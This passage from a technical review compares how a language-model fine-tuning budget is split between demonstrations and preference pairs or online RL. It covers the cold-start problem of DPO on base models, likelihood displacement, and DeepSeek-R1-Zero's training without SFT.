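$$T=\frac{|R_{\text{small}}\cap R_{\text{large}}|}{|R_{\text{small}}|}$$

This is the fraction of the small model's near-optimal shares that are also near-optimal for the large model. In the invented table, the fraction is 0 with no tolerance, because the best share is 25% for the small model and 50% for the large one. At a tolerance of 5% or 10%, it is 1, because all of the small model's near-optimal shares are also near-optimal for the large model.

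### How wide the region is

The experiments used the same four tasks and five shares as *Balancing the Budget*, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples and models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. At a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal region covered 55–75% of the range of shares on most tasks for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures are averages over several budgets, because testing five shares at a single budget can only give the region's width in steps of 25 percentage points.

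The region covers even more of the available range if SFT is never skipped. Wang and colleagues dropped the 0% share from their later cost analysis because it consistently did worse than the others. Without it, the region can be at most 75 points wide, from 25% to 100% SFT, so on most tasks it covers more than half of the remaining range. At the full 75 points, it also includes SFT with no preference data.

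Some of this width is little help in deciding how to split a budget, because training barely changed the score on some tasks. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on the reward model's scale before training and about 2.3 after. A 10% tolerance puts the threshold at about 2.07, just above the untrained model's score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a broad region can reflect such saturation.

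The choice of measure may also favour demonstrations. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by their overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L), whereas Raghavendra and colleagues had asked GPT-4o which summary was better. SFT trains a model to reproduce reference summaries, so an overlap score could easily miss some of what preference pairs add.

The main analysis left out budgets below 5,000 because the results there were noisy and the ranking of the shares changed from one budget to the next, especially for instruction following with Llama and mathematics with Qwen 2.5. Including budgets down to 1,000 weakened the trends without reversing them. Most of the main runs used a single random seed, although three seeds gave similar trends on mathematics and summarisation with Llama. The plateau is therefore well supported for budgets of 5,000 to 15,000, but we can infer little from it about budgets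 near 1,000, where Raghavendra and colleagues place the change from pure SFT to mixtures.

Wang and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with online RL, using GRPO instead of DPO. The regions again widened as the tolerance increased, and they transferred between model sizes better than the single best share did. Results fluctuated more, particularly on helpfulness. These runs generally used the test measure, including ROUGE-L, as the reward, so they show how a budget affects a score that the second stage optimises directly. A developer whose reward is only a rough proxy for the final test could see a different pattern.

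### Do larger models leave more freedom?

At a fixed tolerance, the range of near-optimal splits generally widened as models grew. Part of this widening comes from using a percentage as the tolerance, so it may overstate how much less the split matters for a large model.

In the invented table, ten per cent of the best score is 4 points for the small model and 8 for the large one, so the large model may lose twice as many points. If both models may lose only 4 points, the large model's threshold rises from 72 to 76 and its region shrinks from 75 points wide to 50. That is the same width as the small model's region, so the apparent widening disappears.

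Wang and colleagues ran this check on their own data, setting the permitted loss at a fixed number of points based on the smallest model's score. The widening largely remained for Qwen 2.5. As Llama's size increased, the region widened and then narrowed for instruction following. For mathematics it shrank, and contained only one share for the 8B model. They therefore describe the widening as a result of holding the relative tolerance fixed, and do not claim that larger models are inherently less sensitive to the split.

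A percentage is still reasonable for somebody who wants to keep, say, 95% of the best available performance. But a drop from 80% to 72% correct means 40% more wrong answers, which a user of a mathematics model would notice.

Transfer held up better than widening under the stricter check. In three of the four settings, near-optimal shares from a small model carried over to larger ones more reliably than the exact best share did. The exception was Llama on mathematics, where the best share was the same at every size. The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5 14B, was tested only on mathematics and instruction following. Its near-optimal region for mathematics was slightly narrower than that of the next size down, but transfer remained strong. Neither study tested a model of 70 billion parameters or more, so applying these regions to the largest current systems would be a considerable extrapolation.

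### Choosing a share with a small model

Because the regions transfer, Wang and colleagues propose using a small model to choose the split for a large one:

1. Train the smallest model in the family at all five shares, using the budget planned for the large model.
2. Choose a tolerance of 5–10% and find the small model's near-optimal region.
3. Take the midpoint of that region, or the nearest tested share, for the large model.

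In the invented example with a 10% tolerance, the small model's region runs from 25% to 75%, so the procedure picks 50%, which happens to be the large model's best share. The midpoint is safer than either edge because the region can shift a little between models and still contain it.

Across their Llama and Qwen 2.5 runs from 1B to 8B, the procedure found a share within the large model's region 94.3% of the time at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% of the time at 10%. The success rate at 10% needs a comparison, since with a region that wide even a guess would often land inside it. Wang and colleagues compared shares carried over from the smallest model with a fixed share of 50%:

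| Task and model family | Tolerance | Shares from the small model | Fixed 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

An even split is a decent guess if a 10% loss is acceptable, but a poor one if the limit is 5%. The small-model sweep does well at both limits.

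Wang and colleagues estimate that the five runs on a 1B model with 10,000 examples take about 100 GPU-minutes, the same as one run on an 8B model. But to sweep all five shares, a developer must already have twice as many annotated examples as the budget allows, because the run with a 100% share needs the whole budget in demonstrations and the run with a 0% share needs the whole budget in preference pairs. Annotation is usually more expensive than computing.

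Even without the two extremes, the developer would still need one and a half times the budget. The procedure makes most sense when the data already exists, as it did in these experiments, or when a team expects to collect more data for similar tasks and can reuse the result. For a new task with no data, a developer could run the sweep at a smaller budget, but Wang and colleagues matched the budgets, so their success rates don't cover that case.

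### Fitting the trend to the plateau

Raghavendra and colleagues report that a good split can match a poor one that uses two to five times as much data. Wang and colleagues report that most splits give similar scores. Both findings can be true because scores rise slowly with data, so making up a small difference in score can take many more examples.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fitted power laws for SFT on Llama-3-8B. On those curves, four times as many demonstrations raise the score by about 6% in coding, 12% on Conifer's instructions and 20% in mathematics. A coding model trained on a quarter of the data would therefore score within 10% of one trained on all of it, while a mathematics model would need about 45% of the data to do the same. This suggests that a 10% tolerance is generous, although the curves describe SFT alone and are only a rough guide to two-stage training.

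Performance can also vary across the plateau. At a 5% tolerance, the even split fell outside the region in 40–80% of cases in the three settings above, so the shares clearly were not interchangeable. Raghavendra and colleagues describe which shift in the split tends to improve performance as budgets grow, and Wang and colleagues describe how much performance a developer loses by choosing a split that isn't the best. Wang and colleagues' curves also drew closer together at larger budgets, so the choice may matter less once there is plenty of both kinds of data.

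Differences in method probably contribute too. Wang and colleagues generally made one pass over the data, while Raghavendra and colleagues made two, and Wang's learning rates were a fifth as large. Fewer passes and lower learning rates change the model less at each stage, which could shrink the differences between splits. Doubling the learning rate for Llama's instruction-following runs did not change the main trends, but this check covered only one task and a much smaller change than the fivefold difference between the studies.

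The trend towards preference pairs is a more useful finding than the plateau for a developer who wants the last few per cent of performance or has to pay for every example. Because of the plateau, a developer who already has 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs is unlikely to gain much by discarding demonstrations to reach a better-looking ratio.

### Tests that differ from the training data

Both studies trained each model on data that closely matched its test. A mathematics model, for example, was both trained and tested on grade-school problems. Developers often want a skill to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and the best split for that can differ.

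*EvoLM* (2025) divided 100,000 examples between SFT and RL, using models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The SFT share was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and each stage made four passes over its data. On tests similar to the training data, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations until about 70,000. On tests from other domains, the models did best with 10,000 demonstrations and 90,000 RL examples.

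The result on familiar tests conflicts with the trend that Raghavendra and colleagues found on similar tests. This experiment used RL instead of DPO in the second stage, and its base models had seen only around 200 billion tokens of text, far fewer than Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5. A base model trained on less text may need to learn more from demonstrations. Either difference could explain the conflict, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effects. It does show that a small SFT share is not always best, even with a large budget.

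Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tests in biology. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, they divided eight training passes between SFT and GRPO. The models had to trace how a DNA variant leads to a disease, or choose a drug target from gene-activity data. One to three passes of SFT followed by GRPO generally gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar biological pathways and diseases, while longer SFT tended to help on familiar ones. On unfamiliar DNA problems, accuracy reached about 78% with a short SFT stage before GRPO, compared with 71% and 68% for the two models trained only with SFT.

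However, Fesser and colleagues divided training time, so their result doesn't translate directly into a data budget. Every SFT pass uses the same demonstrations, so training for one pass requires as many demonstrations as training for three. An RL pass also takes more compute than an SFT pass.

### Should the first thousand examples be demonstrations?

The evidence suggests using the first thousand or so examples for demonstrations and most of the rest for preference pairs, though this is an interpretation that neither budget study tested directly. If SFT serves a roughly fixed purpose, such as teaching the model to answer in a usable form, the number of demonstrations needed should stay about the same as the budget grows, so their share should fall.

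| Total budget | 1,000 demonstrations as a share | Demonstrations at a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 250 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2,500 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 5,000 |

Several results fit this rule. SFT alone works best up to about 1,000 examples, and beyond that the best share of demonstrations falls. In the comparison of 5,000 with 20,000 examples, going from 1,250 demonstrations to 15,000 made almost no difference. The rule also allows for a plateau, since demonstrations beyond what the model needs should do little harm until they leave too few preference pairs.

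But for budgets above 4,000 examples, the rule gives a demonstration share between 0 and 25%, and neither main grid tested any share in that range. At 20,000 examples, the smallest nonzero SFT stage in Raghavendra and colleagues' grid had 5,000 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues included a 12.5% share in a denser grid for Llama on mathematics and summarisation, or 625 demonstrations at a budget of 5,000 and 1,875 at 15,000. They used that grid to check the widths and transfer rates, which came out much the same, and did not try to find the smallest sufficient number of demonstrations.

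The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it looks. SFT's win at 1,000 examples means that, at that budget, the last 250 demonstrations are worth more than 250 preference pairs. If 19,000 preference pairs followed, those 250 demonstrations might be worth less, because preference optimisation could teach some of the same things, or worth more, because a better starting point would improve everything after it. The results that locate the threshold also come from a range of budgets that Wang and colleagues found too noisy to include in their main analysis.

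Theory doesn't guarantee that the SFT share should fall as budgets grow, either. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple network that learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. In SFT, the network gets feedback on every decision, though some of the labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only when the whole series is correct. If it makes each decision correctly with probability $P$, it earns the reward for $T$ decisions with probability $P^T$. For six decisions, that probability is under 2% when the network is guessing and 53% when it gets each decision right 90% of the time.

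In this model, with pretraining quality held fixed, a larger fine-tuning budget moved the best split towards SFT, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Longer SFT got RL started and also improved the accuracy RL eventually reached. Better pretraining and noisier labels both moved the best split towards RL.

I would not be accurate to treat this as a forecast for real annotation budgets.

Patel and colleagues divide computing time, treat labels as free, and train only a single layer on top of frozen features. Their result still shows that a falling SFT share needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from SFT coming first.

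A direct test would fix the budget at 20,000 examples and compare 1,000 demonstrations with 5,000, on several tasks and with every weight trainable. The closest existing evidence comes from a smaller set of runs by Raghavendra and colleagues. They cut the SFT share of a 10,000-example budget to 10%, 1% and zero, and found that even 10% helped a great deal in mathematics.

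## Why does DPO on an untuned base model fall short, and how little instruction data repairs it?

DPO can shift a base model's style without any demonstrations if the model is large enough and there are many preference pairs. It is much worse at teaching a kind of answer the base model rarely writes, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem. This weakness is called the cold-start problem, and in the most direct test of a remedy, using 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples as demonstrations fixed most of it.

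### Ten thousand examples with few demonstrations or none

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra et al.) tested DPO directly on Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. SFT helped at every size, but DPO alone improved the two smaller models little or not at all on any of the four tasks. The 8B model got better at summarisation and instruction following once it had enough preference pairs, but gained only modestly in mathematics.

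The team then held the 8B model's budget at 10,000 examples and cut the SFT share from 10% (1,000 demonstrations) to 1% (100) and then to zero, with preference data making up the rest. They tested this on mathematics and instruction following, using both DPO and KTO.

In mathematics, an SFT share of under 10% raised accuracy by 15–20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share grew. KTO also did better after a little SFT, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's loss.

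SFT on 1,000 demonstrations teaches the model a good deal of mathematics by itself. The gain in mathematics from raising the SFT share from zero to 10% therefore combines what SFT teaches directly with what it allows DPO to learn afterwards.

### What the models wrote

The averages don't show how the models failed, so Raghavendra and colleagues also checked answers to 50 GSM8K test problems by hand. They recorded whether the final answer was right, whether the model showed any step-by-step working, and whether it followed the exact format specified in the system message.

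The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, despite the instruction to work in numbered steps. DPO on 10,000 preference pairs produced some step-by-step working, but it didn't teach the exact format or make the answers much more accurate. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs followed the format and solved substantially more problems.

In one of the problems, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

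- The base model answered $200, with no working.
- After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the model set out the steps correctly and found that the heels cost $99. It then subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and answered $94.
- After DPO on 10,000 pairs and no SFT, the model wrote numbered lines, claimed that the boots cost $38, and then repeated one meaningless line about the total cost.
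- After both stages, the model gave a correct solution in the right format.

DPO alone moved the model towards long, numbered answers without teaching it to work through them to a result. Answer lengths are consistent with this. The training answers averaged 457 characters and the base model's averaged 289. DPO alone nearly doubled the base model's average to 568, while SFT followed by DPO gave an average of 446.

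### The pull of the reference model

Raghavendra and colleagues say DPO falls short because the base model's usual replies are far from the answers it is being trained to give. DPO penalises departures from the reference model, and a worked solution is a large departure from a one-word reply. After a little SFT, the reference model already writes worked solutions, so DPO doesn't have to move the trained model as far from it. They credit this idea of a compatible reference model to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

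The closed-form solution, in which the best policy is the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled, lets us put numbers on this account. Suppose the reference model answers in the wanted format with probability $p$, and every answer in that format earns a reward higher by $\Delta$ than every answer outside it. The best policy then uses the format with a probability $q$ that satisfies

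$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\beta\,\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

The next table shows the reward gap needed to raise the format to 50% when beta is 0.1. The last column converts that gap into a judge's preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Format's probability under the reference model | Reward gap needed | How often a judge must prefer the format |
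|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.46 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.22 | 55% |
| 30% | 0.085 | 52% |

A better starting point makes the task easier: starting from 0.1% requires a gap about eight times as large as starting from 30%. But even the largest gap in the table is modest. At a beta of 0.1, the formula raises the judge's odds to the tenth power, so a judge who prefers the format by two to one multiplies the format's odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. That is enough to lift it from 0.1% to 50%. Most judges would surely prefer a correct worked solution to a wrong one-word answer by more than two to one.

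The penalty therefore looks too weak to explain the failure by itself, and the experiment with beta supports this. Raghavendra and colleagues lowered beta below 0.1 in DPO runs on the base model, with 1,000 and with 10,000 preference pairs, and performance on mathematics improved only slightly. Halving beta squares the factor by which a given reward gap multiplies the odds, so performance would probably have improved much more if the penalty had been the main obstacle.

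### What preference pairs leave out

The closed-form solution assumes a known reward for every possible answer. DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, and if both answers in a pair have the wanted format, the pair provides very little information about the format's value.

For a shared opening, we can show this exactly. Suppose both answers begin with the same words $s$, such as "Step 1:", and continue with $u_w$ and $u_l$. The log-probability of an answer is the log-probability of its opening plus that of the rest given the opening. The opening therefore drops out of the difference:

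$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\log\pi(u_w\mid x,s)-\log\pi(u_l\mid x,s)$$

The same cancellation happens for the reference model, so the DPO loss does not depend on how likely the model is to open with "Step 1:". Later labels such as "Step 2:" don't cancel exactly, because different words come before them. But DPO makes them more likely in one answer and less likely in the other, which is a poor way to teach a model to use them. SFT raises the probability of all these tokens in every demonstration.

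This probably mattered a lot in the mathematics runs, where the answers in the preference pairs came from a model that had already been through SFT. Some pairs would have compared a tidy worked solution with an untidy one, but few would have compared a worked solution with a one-word reply like those the base model gave.

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. A base model has only three possible answers to a problem, each with its own adjustable score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. Beta is 0.1, and judges prefer the correct worked solution to either alternative by three to one. In this simple setup, DPO raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged.

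| Answer | Base model | DPO, rejected answer is the faulty solution | DPO, rejected answer is the bare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct worked solution | 0.02% | 4.6% | 91% |
| Faulty worked solution | 0.08% | under 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Bare number | 99.9% | 95% | 8% |

In both cases, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $3^{10}$, about 59,000. When the rejected answer is a faulty solution, most of the training goes into separating two answers that the base model rarely gives. The model learns which worked solution is better but still replies with a bare number 95% of the time.

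A developer could supply the missing comparison by sampling some of the rejected answers from the base model. SFT makes this less important, because once the model normally writes worked solutions, it needs to learn the difference between good and bad ones.

### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely

A poor starting point can also aggravate a weakness in DPO's loss, which falls whenever the gap between the two answers widens.

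Take a pair with these log-probabilities, again with a beta of 0.1:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −80 | −85 | −5 |
| Rejected answer | −60 | −95 | −35 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After training, the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities is 30, which beta scales to 3, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(3)$, about 0.049. The DPO loss has fallen sharply even though the preferred answer is now about 148 times less likely than it was. The SFT loss on that answer would have risen from 80 to 85.

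Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It cannot happen in the three-answer example, where each answer has its own score, but in a real network all answers depend on the same weights. Two worked solutions to one problem share much of their wording, so an update that makes the rejected one much less likely can easily make the preferred one less likely too.

DPO's loss doesn't control where the lost probability goes. After SFT, most of the other answers a model might give are at least attempts at the question in roughly the right form. A base model has many more bad options, such as continuing the list of questions or repeating a line until it reaches the length limit, so moving the same amount of probability is likely to do more damage without SFT.

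Displacement could produce output like the repeated line in the boots problem, but one bad answer isn't enough to identify the cause. The log-probabilities of the preferred answers during training would be much better evidence. DPO already computes them, so a developer can monitor for displacement with almost no extra computation.

### Evidence from other base models

Earlier work had found that DPO performs poorly without SFT. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B in four ways. Their SFT data was about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, and their preference data covered 64,000 prompts. AlpacaEval, the second test below, measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

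| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues concluded that a model cannot learn from feedback at all without SFT, but their example suggests a narrower failure. When asked about overtaking the runner in second place, the model trained only with DPO gave the right answer, in the same words as the model trained with both SFT and DPO, but then kept printing the markers that open each speaker's turn.

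How DPO treats features that both answers share could also explain this. If the preferred and rejected answers end with the same end-of-turn marker, DPO makes that marker more likely after one and less likely after the other. The model therefore gets little consistent training in when to stop, whereas SFT trains it to stop after every demonstration.

The two-stage model in this comparison also trained on an extra 200,000 examples, so the result shows that a large SFT stage helps, but not how small that stage could be.

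*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compared DPO with SFT from two starting points, Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Each run lasted 700 steps of 16 examples and used LoRA or a more memory-efficient variant of it. After training on data about helpfulness, the models had these win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's prompts:

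| Starting model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.1% | 15.3% |

The better method depends on the starting point. DPO didn't make the base model forget what it knew. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 59.0% before DPO and 59.4% after. But DPO hurt its open-ended writing, where the model has to choose among a vast number of possible answers.

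The researchers suggest that DPO on an untuned model falls short because DPO uses the language model itself to represent rewards, and an untuned model does this poorly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every answer has an implied reward of zero, whether or not the model has been tuned. An untuned model therefore can't start with worse rewards, but it might have more trouble learning the right ones. The experiment doesn't separate this possibility from missing comparisons or displacement.

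*Insights into Alignment* (2024) found that the choice of method also matters. It applied four preference methods to Mistral-7B without SFT and compared the resulting models with an SFT model. In dialogue, DPO and its close relative IPO scored below SFT, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. CPO's result makes sense because its loss includes an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

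The KTO result is harder to reconcile with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that KTO benefited from a small SFT stage, but the two are compatible. KTO without SFT can match SFT alone and still fall short of SFT followed by KTO. A base model is also much closer to adequate dialogue than to mathematics in a prescribed format.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) repeats the usual advice to run SFT before DPO but adds little evidence for it. Feng and Pilanci propose an alternative to DPO that needs less compute and trains a small network on top of a frozen language model. They observe that DPO on stored answers often fails to beat a large SFT model and works well only after SFT, whereas ORPO, which includes an SFT term in its loss, depends less on prior SFT.

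Their benchmark scores come from runs that began with SFT, so they can't show what happens without it. DPO's measured effect also depends on the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on a general preference dataset, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.0 to 3.9 but raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7% to 19%. A low score after DPO in this study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that SFT was skipped.

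Feng and Pilanci also give an example of DPO working on Llama-3.1-8B with no SFT. After training on tutoring conversations, the model answered a student's question about glucose with a clear numbered explanation. This is only one answer, but it fits the finding that an 8B model can learn a style from preference pairs alone. Explanations of glucose are common in ordinary text, so the base model already had much of what it needed.

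A low learning rate may partly explain why DPO did poorly in these comparisons. *Zephyr* used a learning rate 40 times lower for DPO than for SFT, *Balancing the Budget* used one ten times lower, and the 2024 LoRA study used one four times lower. Small updates make sense for refining a tuned model, but a base model has to change more. A fairer test of skipping SFT would tune DPO's learning rate and training length separately for the base model.

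### When DPO alone matches SFT

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, report an apparent counterexample. They trained all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They had 283,011 training examples.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
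| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The four results are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, and each comes from a single run, so their ranking means little. But the model clearly learned the task with DPO and no SFT, and it is far smaller than the models on which Raghavendra and colleagues saw DPO fail.

Feng and Yang attribute this to the way they built the pairs. The model had only two possible outputs, "same" and "different". The correct label was always preferred and the wrong label always rejected, so each pair contained the same information as a demonstration.

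The two losses are in fact almost identical here. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label. With only two labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang write the DPO loss without a reference model, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

Beta only rescales the difference, and both losses push $z$ up on every example. Likelihood displacement is impossible, because any probability that the wrong label loses must go to the correct one. The pair also covers everything the model can output, so no comparison is missing.

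DPO can therefore replace SFT when the preferred and rejected answers together cover all the options. A yes-or-no decision about whether to block a post could meet that condition. Writing a summary or solving a problem in words does not, because one rejected answer covers only a tiny part of the possible mistakes. Feng and Yang's other task was continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, but they report DPO on it only after SFT, so their result doesn't extend to open-ended text.

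### How few demonstrations are enough?

For a single task with a strict format, a reasonable estimate is that a model needs 100 to 1,000 demonstrations before DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues show that 1,000 are enough for DPO to work in grade-school mathematics. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx earlier found that formatting mistakes on such problems mostly levelled off after 100 demonstrations, so the 1% share probably teaches much of the format.

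The other 900 demonstrations are still useful because they also teach mathematics. Under the power law for Llama-3-8B, SFT alone would give about 36% accuracy with 100 demonstrations and 48% with 1,000. If DPO after 1,000 demonstrations beats DPO after 100, the extra accuracy could therefore come from better reasoning rather than further repair of the cold start.

Style has no such clear threshold. Even without SFT, DPO eventually improves an 8B base model's summaries and instruction following, and each addition of SFT data improves them a little more. A general assistant may need more SFT data than the figure for mathematics, because it has to learn several formats.

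A developer can roughly estimate a base model's need for instruction data before paying for any. They can sample a few hundred answers from the model, using the planned prompts, and count how many have the right form and stop where they should. If 30% do, the model already produces enough such answers for preference training. If almost none do, the developer should add demonstrations until such answers are common. The check is quick, but the rule is inferred from the reasoning above and still needs an experiment to confirm it.

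A developer with 10,000 preference pairs could run SFT on the preferred answers from 1,000 of them and use the other 9,000 for DPO, since preferred answers can also serve as demonstrations.

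## Can online reinforcement learning start without instruction data?

Online RL can start from a base model with no demonstrations if the model occasionally produces a good answer and the reward can distinguish it from worse ones. DeepSeek has done this at large scale in mathematics and coding, and academic researchers have done it at a smaller scale for chat. A few thousand demonstrations still help a lot, especially if the model is meant to be a general assistant. Some of the base models that did best without SFT probably had instruction data in their pretraining mix.

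### Why occasional successes are enough

DPO on stored pairs does little to suppress a base model's usual replies, because those replies rarely appear in the pairs. Online RL trains on the model's own answers, so a reply that is just a number gets a low score and becomes less likely. When the model happens to write a correct worked solution, every token in it becomes more likely, including the formatting tokens.

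GRPO gives each answer in a group of $G$ an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. If one is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are only 1 and −1, so GRPO gives a rare success more weight than a common one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat this as a bias towards very hard or very easy questions, and remove the division by the standard deviation.

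If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, a group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$:

| Success rate per answer | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |

DeepSeek used 32 questions per update and 16 answers per question. At a success rate of 0.1%, that gives about one useful group of answers every two updates. At 1% it gives almost five per update, and at 10% about 26. Training can therefore start from a base model with a 1% success rate, though progress will be slow, but at 0.1% nearly all of the computation is wasted.

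These figures assume that every question is equally hard. If the model instead succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, its average success rate is still 1%, but the share of useful groups of 16 falls from 15% to 8%, and the model gets no signal from the other 90% of the questions.

Larger groups reduce the problem but require more computation. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 contains a success 6.2% of the time, about eight times as often as a group of 8, but takes eight times as many samples. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a blog post accompanying a paper of the same name, compared groups of 5 and 64 on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Both sizes usually reached similar final accuracy, and the smaller groups used less computation early in training. This held even for questions that the base model had solved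 at most 8 times in 64 attempts.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero achieved

The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and applied GRPO with no SFT. Their fixed prompt described a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part.

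The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to using the tags. Rewarding the tags helps with the cold start, because the model can still learn the format from a group with no correct answers if some of the answers use the tags and others don't.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 updates, which used about 5.3 million sampled answers. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also started to check its work and try other approaches, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. RL probably amplified this behaviour rather than creating it, since Liu and colleagues found similar self-corrections in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL.

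The starting accuracy matters as much as the final one. If every problem had a 15.6% success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy was already about 55% near the start of training. R1-Zero therefore shows that RL can improve a base model that often succeeds, but it provides little evidence about models that almost never succeed.

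Its reference model also constrained training very little. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient, which plays the role of beta, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates. In the closed-form solution with a beta of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because a program that checks numerical answers, unlike a reward model, stays reliable on unfamiliar answers.

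DeepSeek still needed data when it skipped SFT. Its collection of reasoning problems had about 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, each with an answer or test cases that a program could use to check the model's output. RL removed the need for worked solutions to those questions.

### What a small cold-start set repaired

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it gave its final answer without an explanation. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, compared with 58.6% for the base model, so RL on reasoning problems had made it worse at following instructions.

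Guo and colleagues developed DeepSeek-R1 to fix these faults, and began its training with SFT on "thousands" of cold-start demonstrations. They don't give an exact number. The demonstrations came largely from R1-Zero, which had been trained by RL without SFT. They sampled several of its solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results.

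The team published scores for each stage of training:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold-start SFT | After the first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |

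The first and third columns give the closest comparison of RL with and without a cold start. The demonstrations added about 25 points on IFEval and 31 on AlpacaEval 2. Nearly all of the IFEval gain came from SFT and remained after RL. In mathematics, the cold-start model did slightly worse than R1-Zero on AIME and much worse on the Chinese olympiad.

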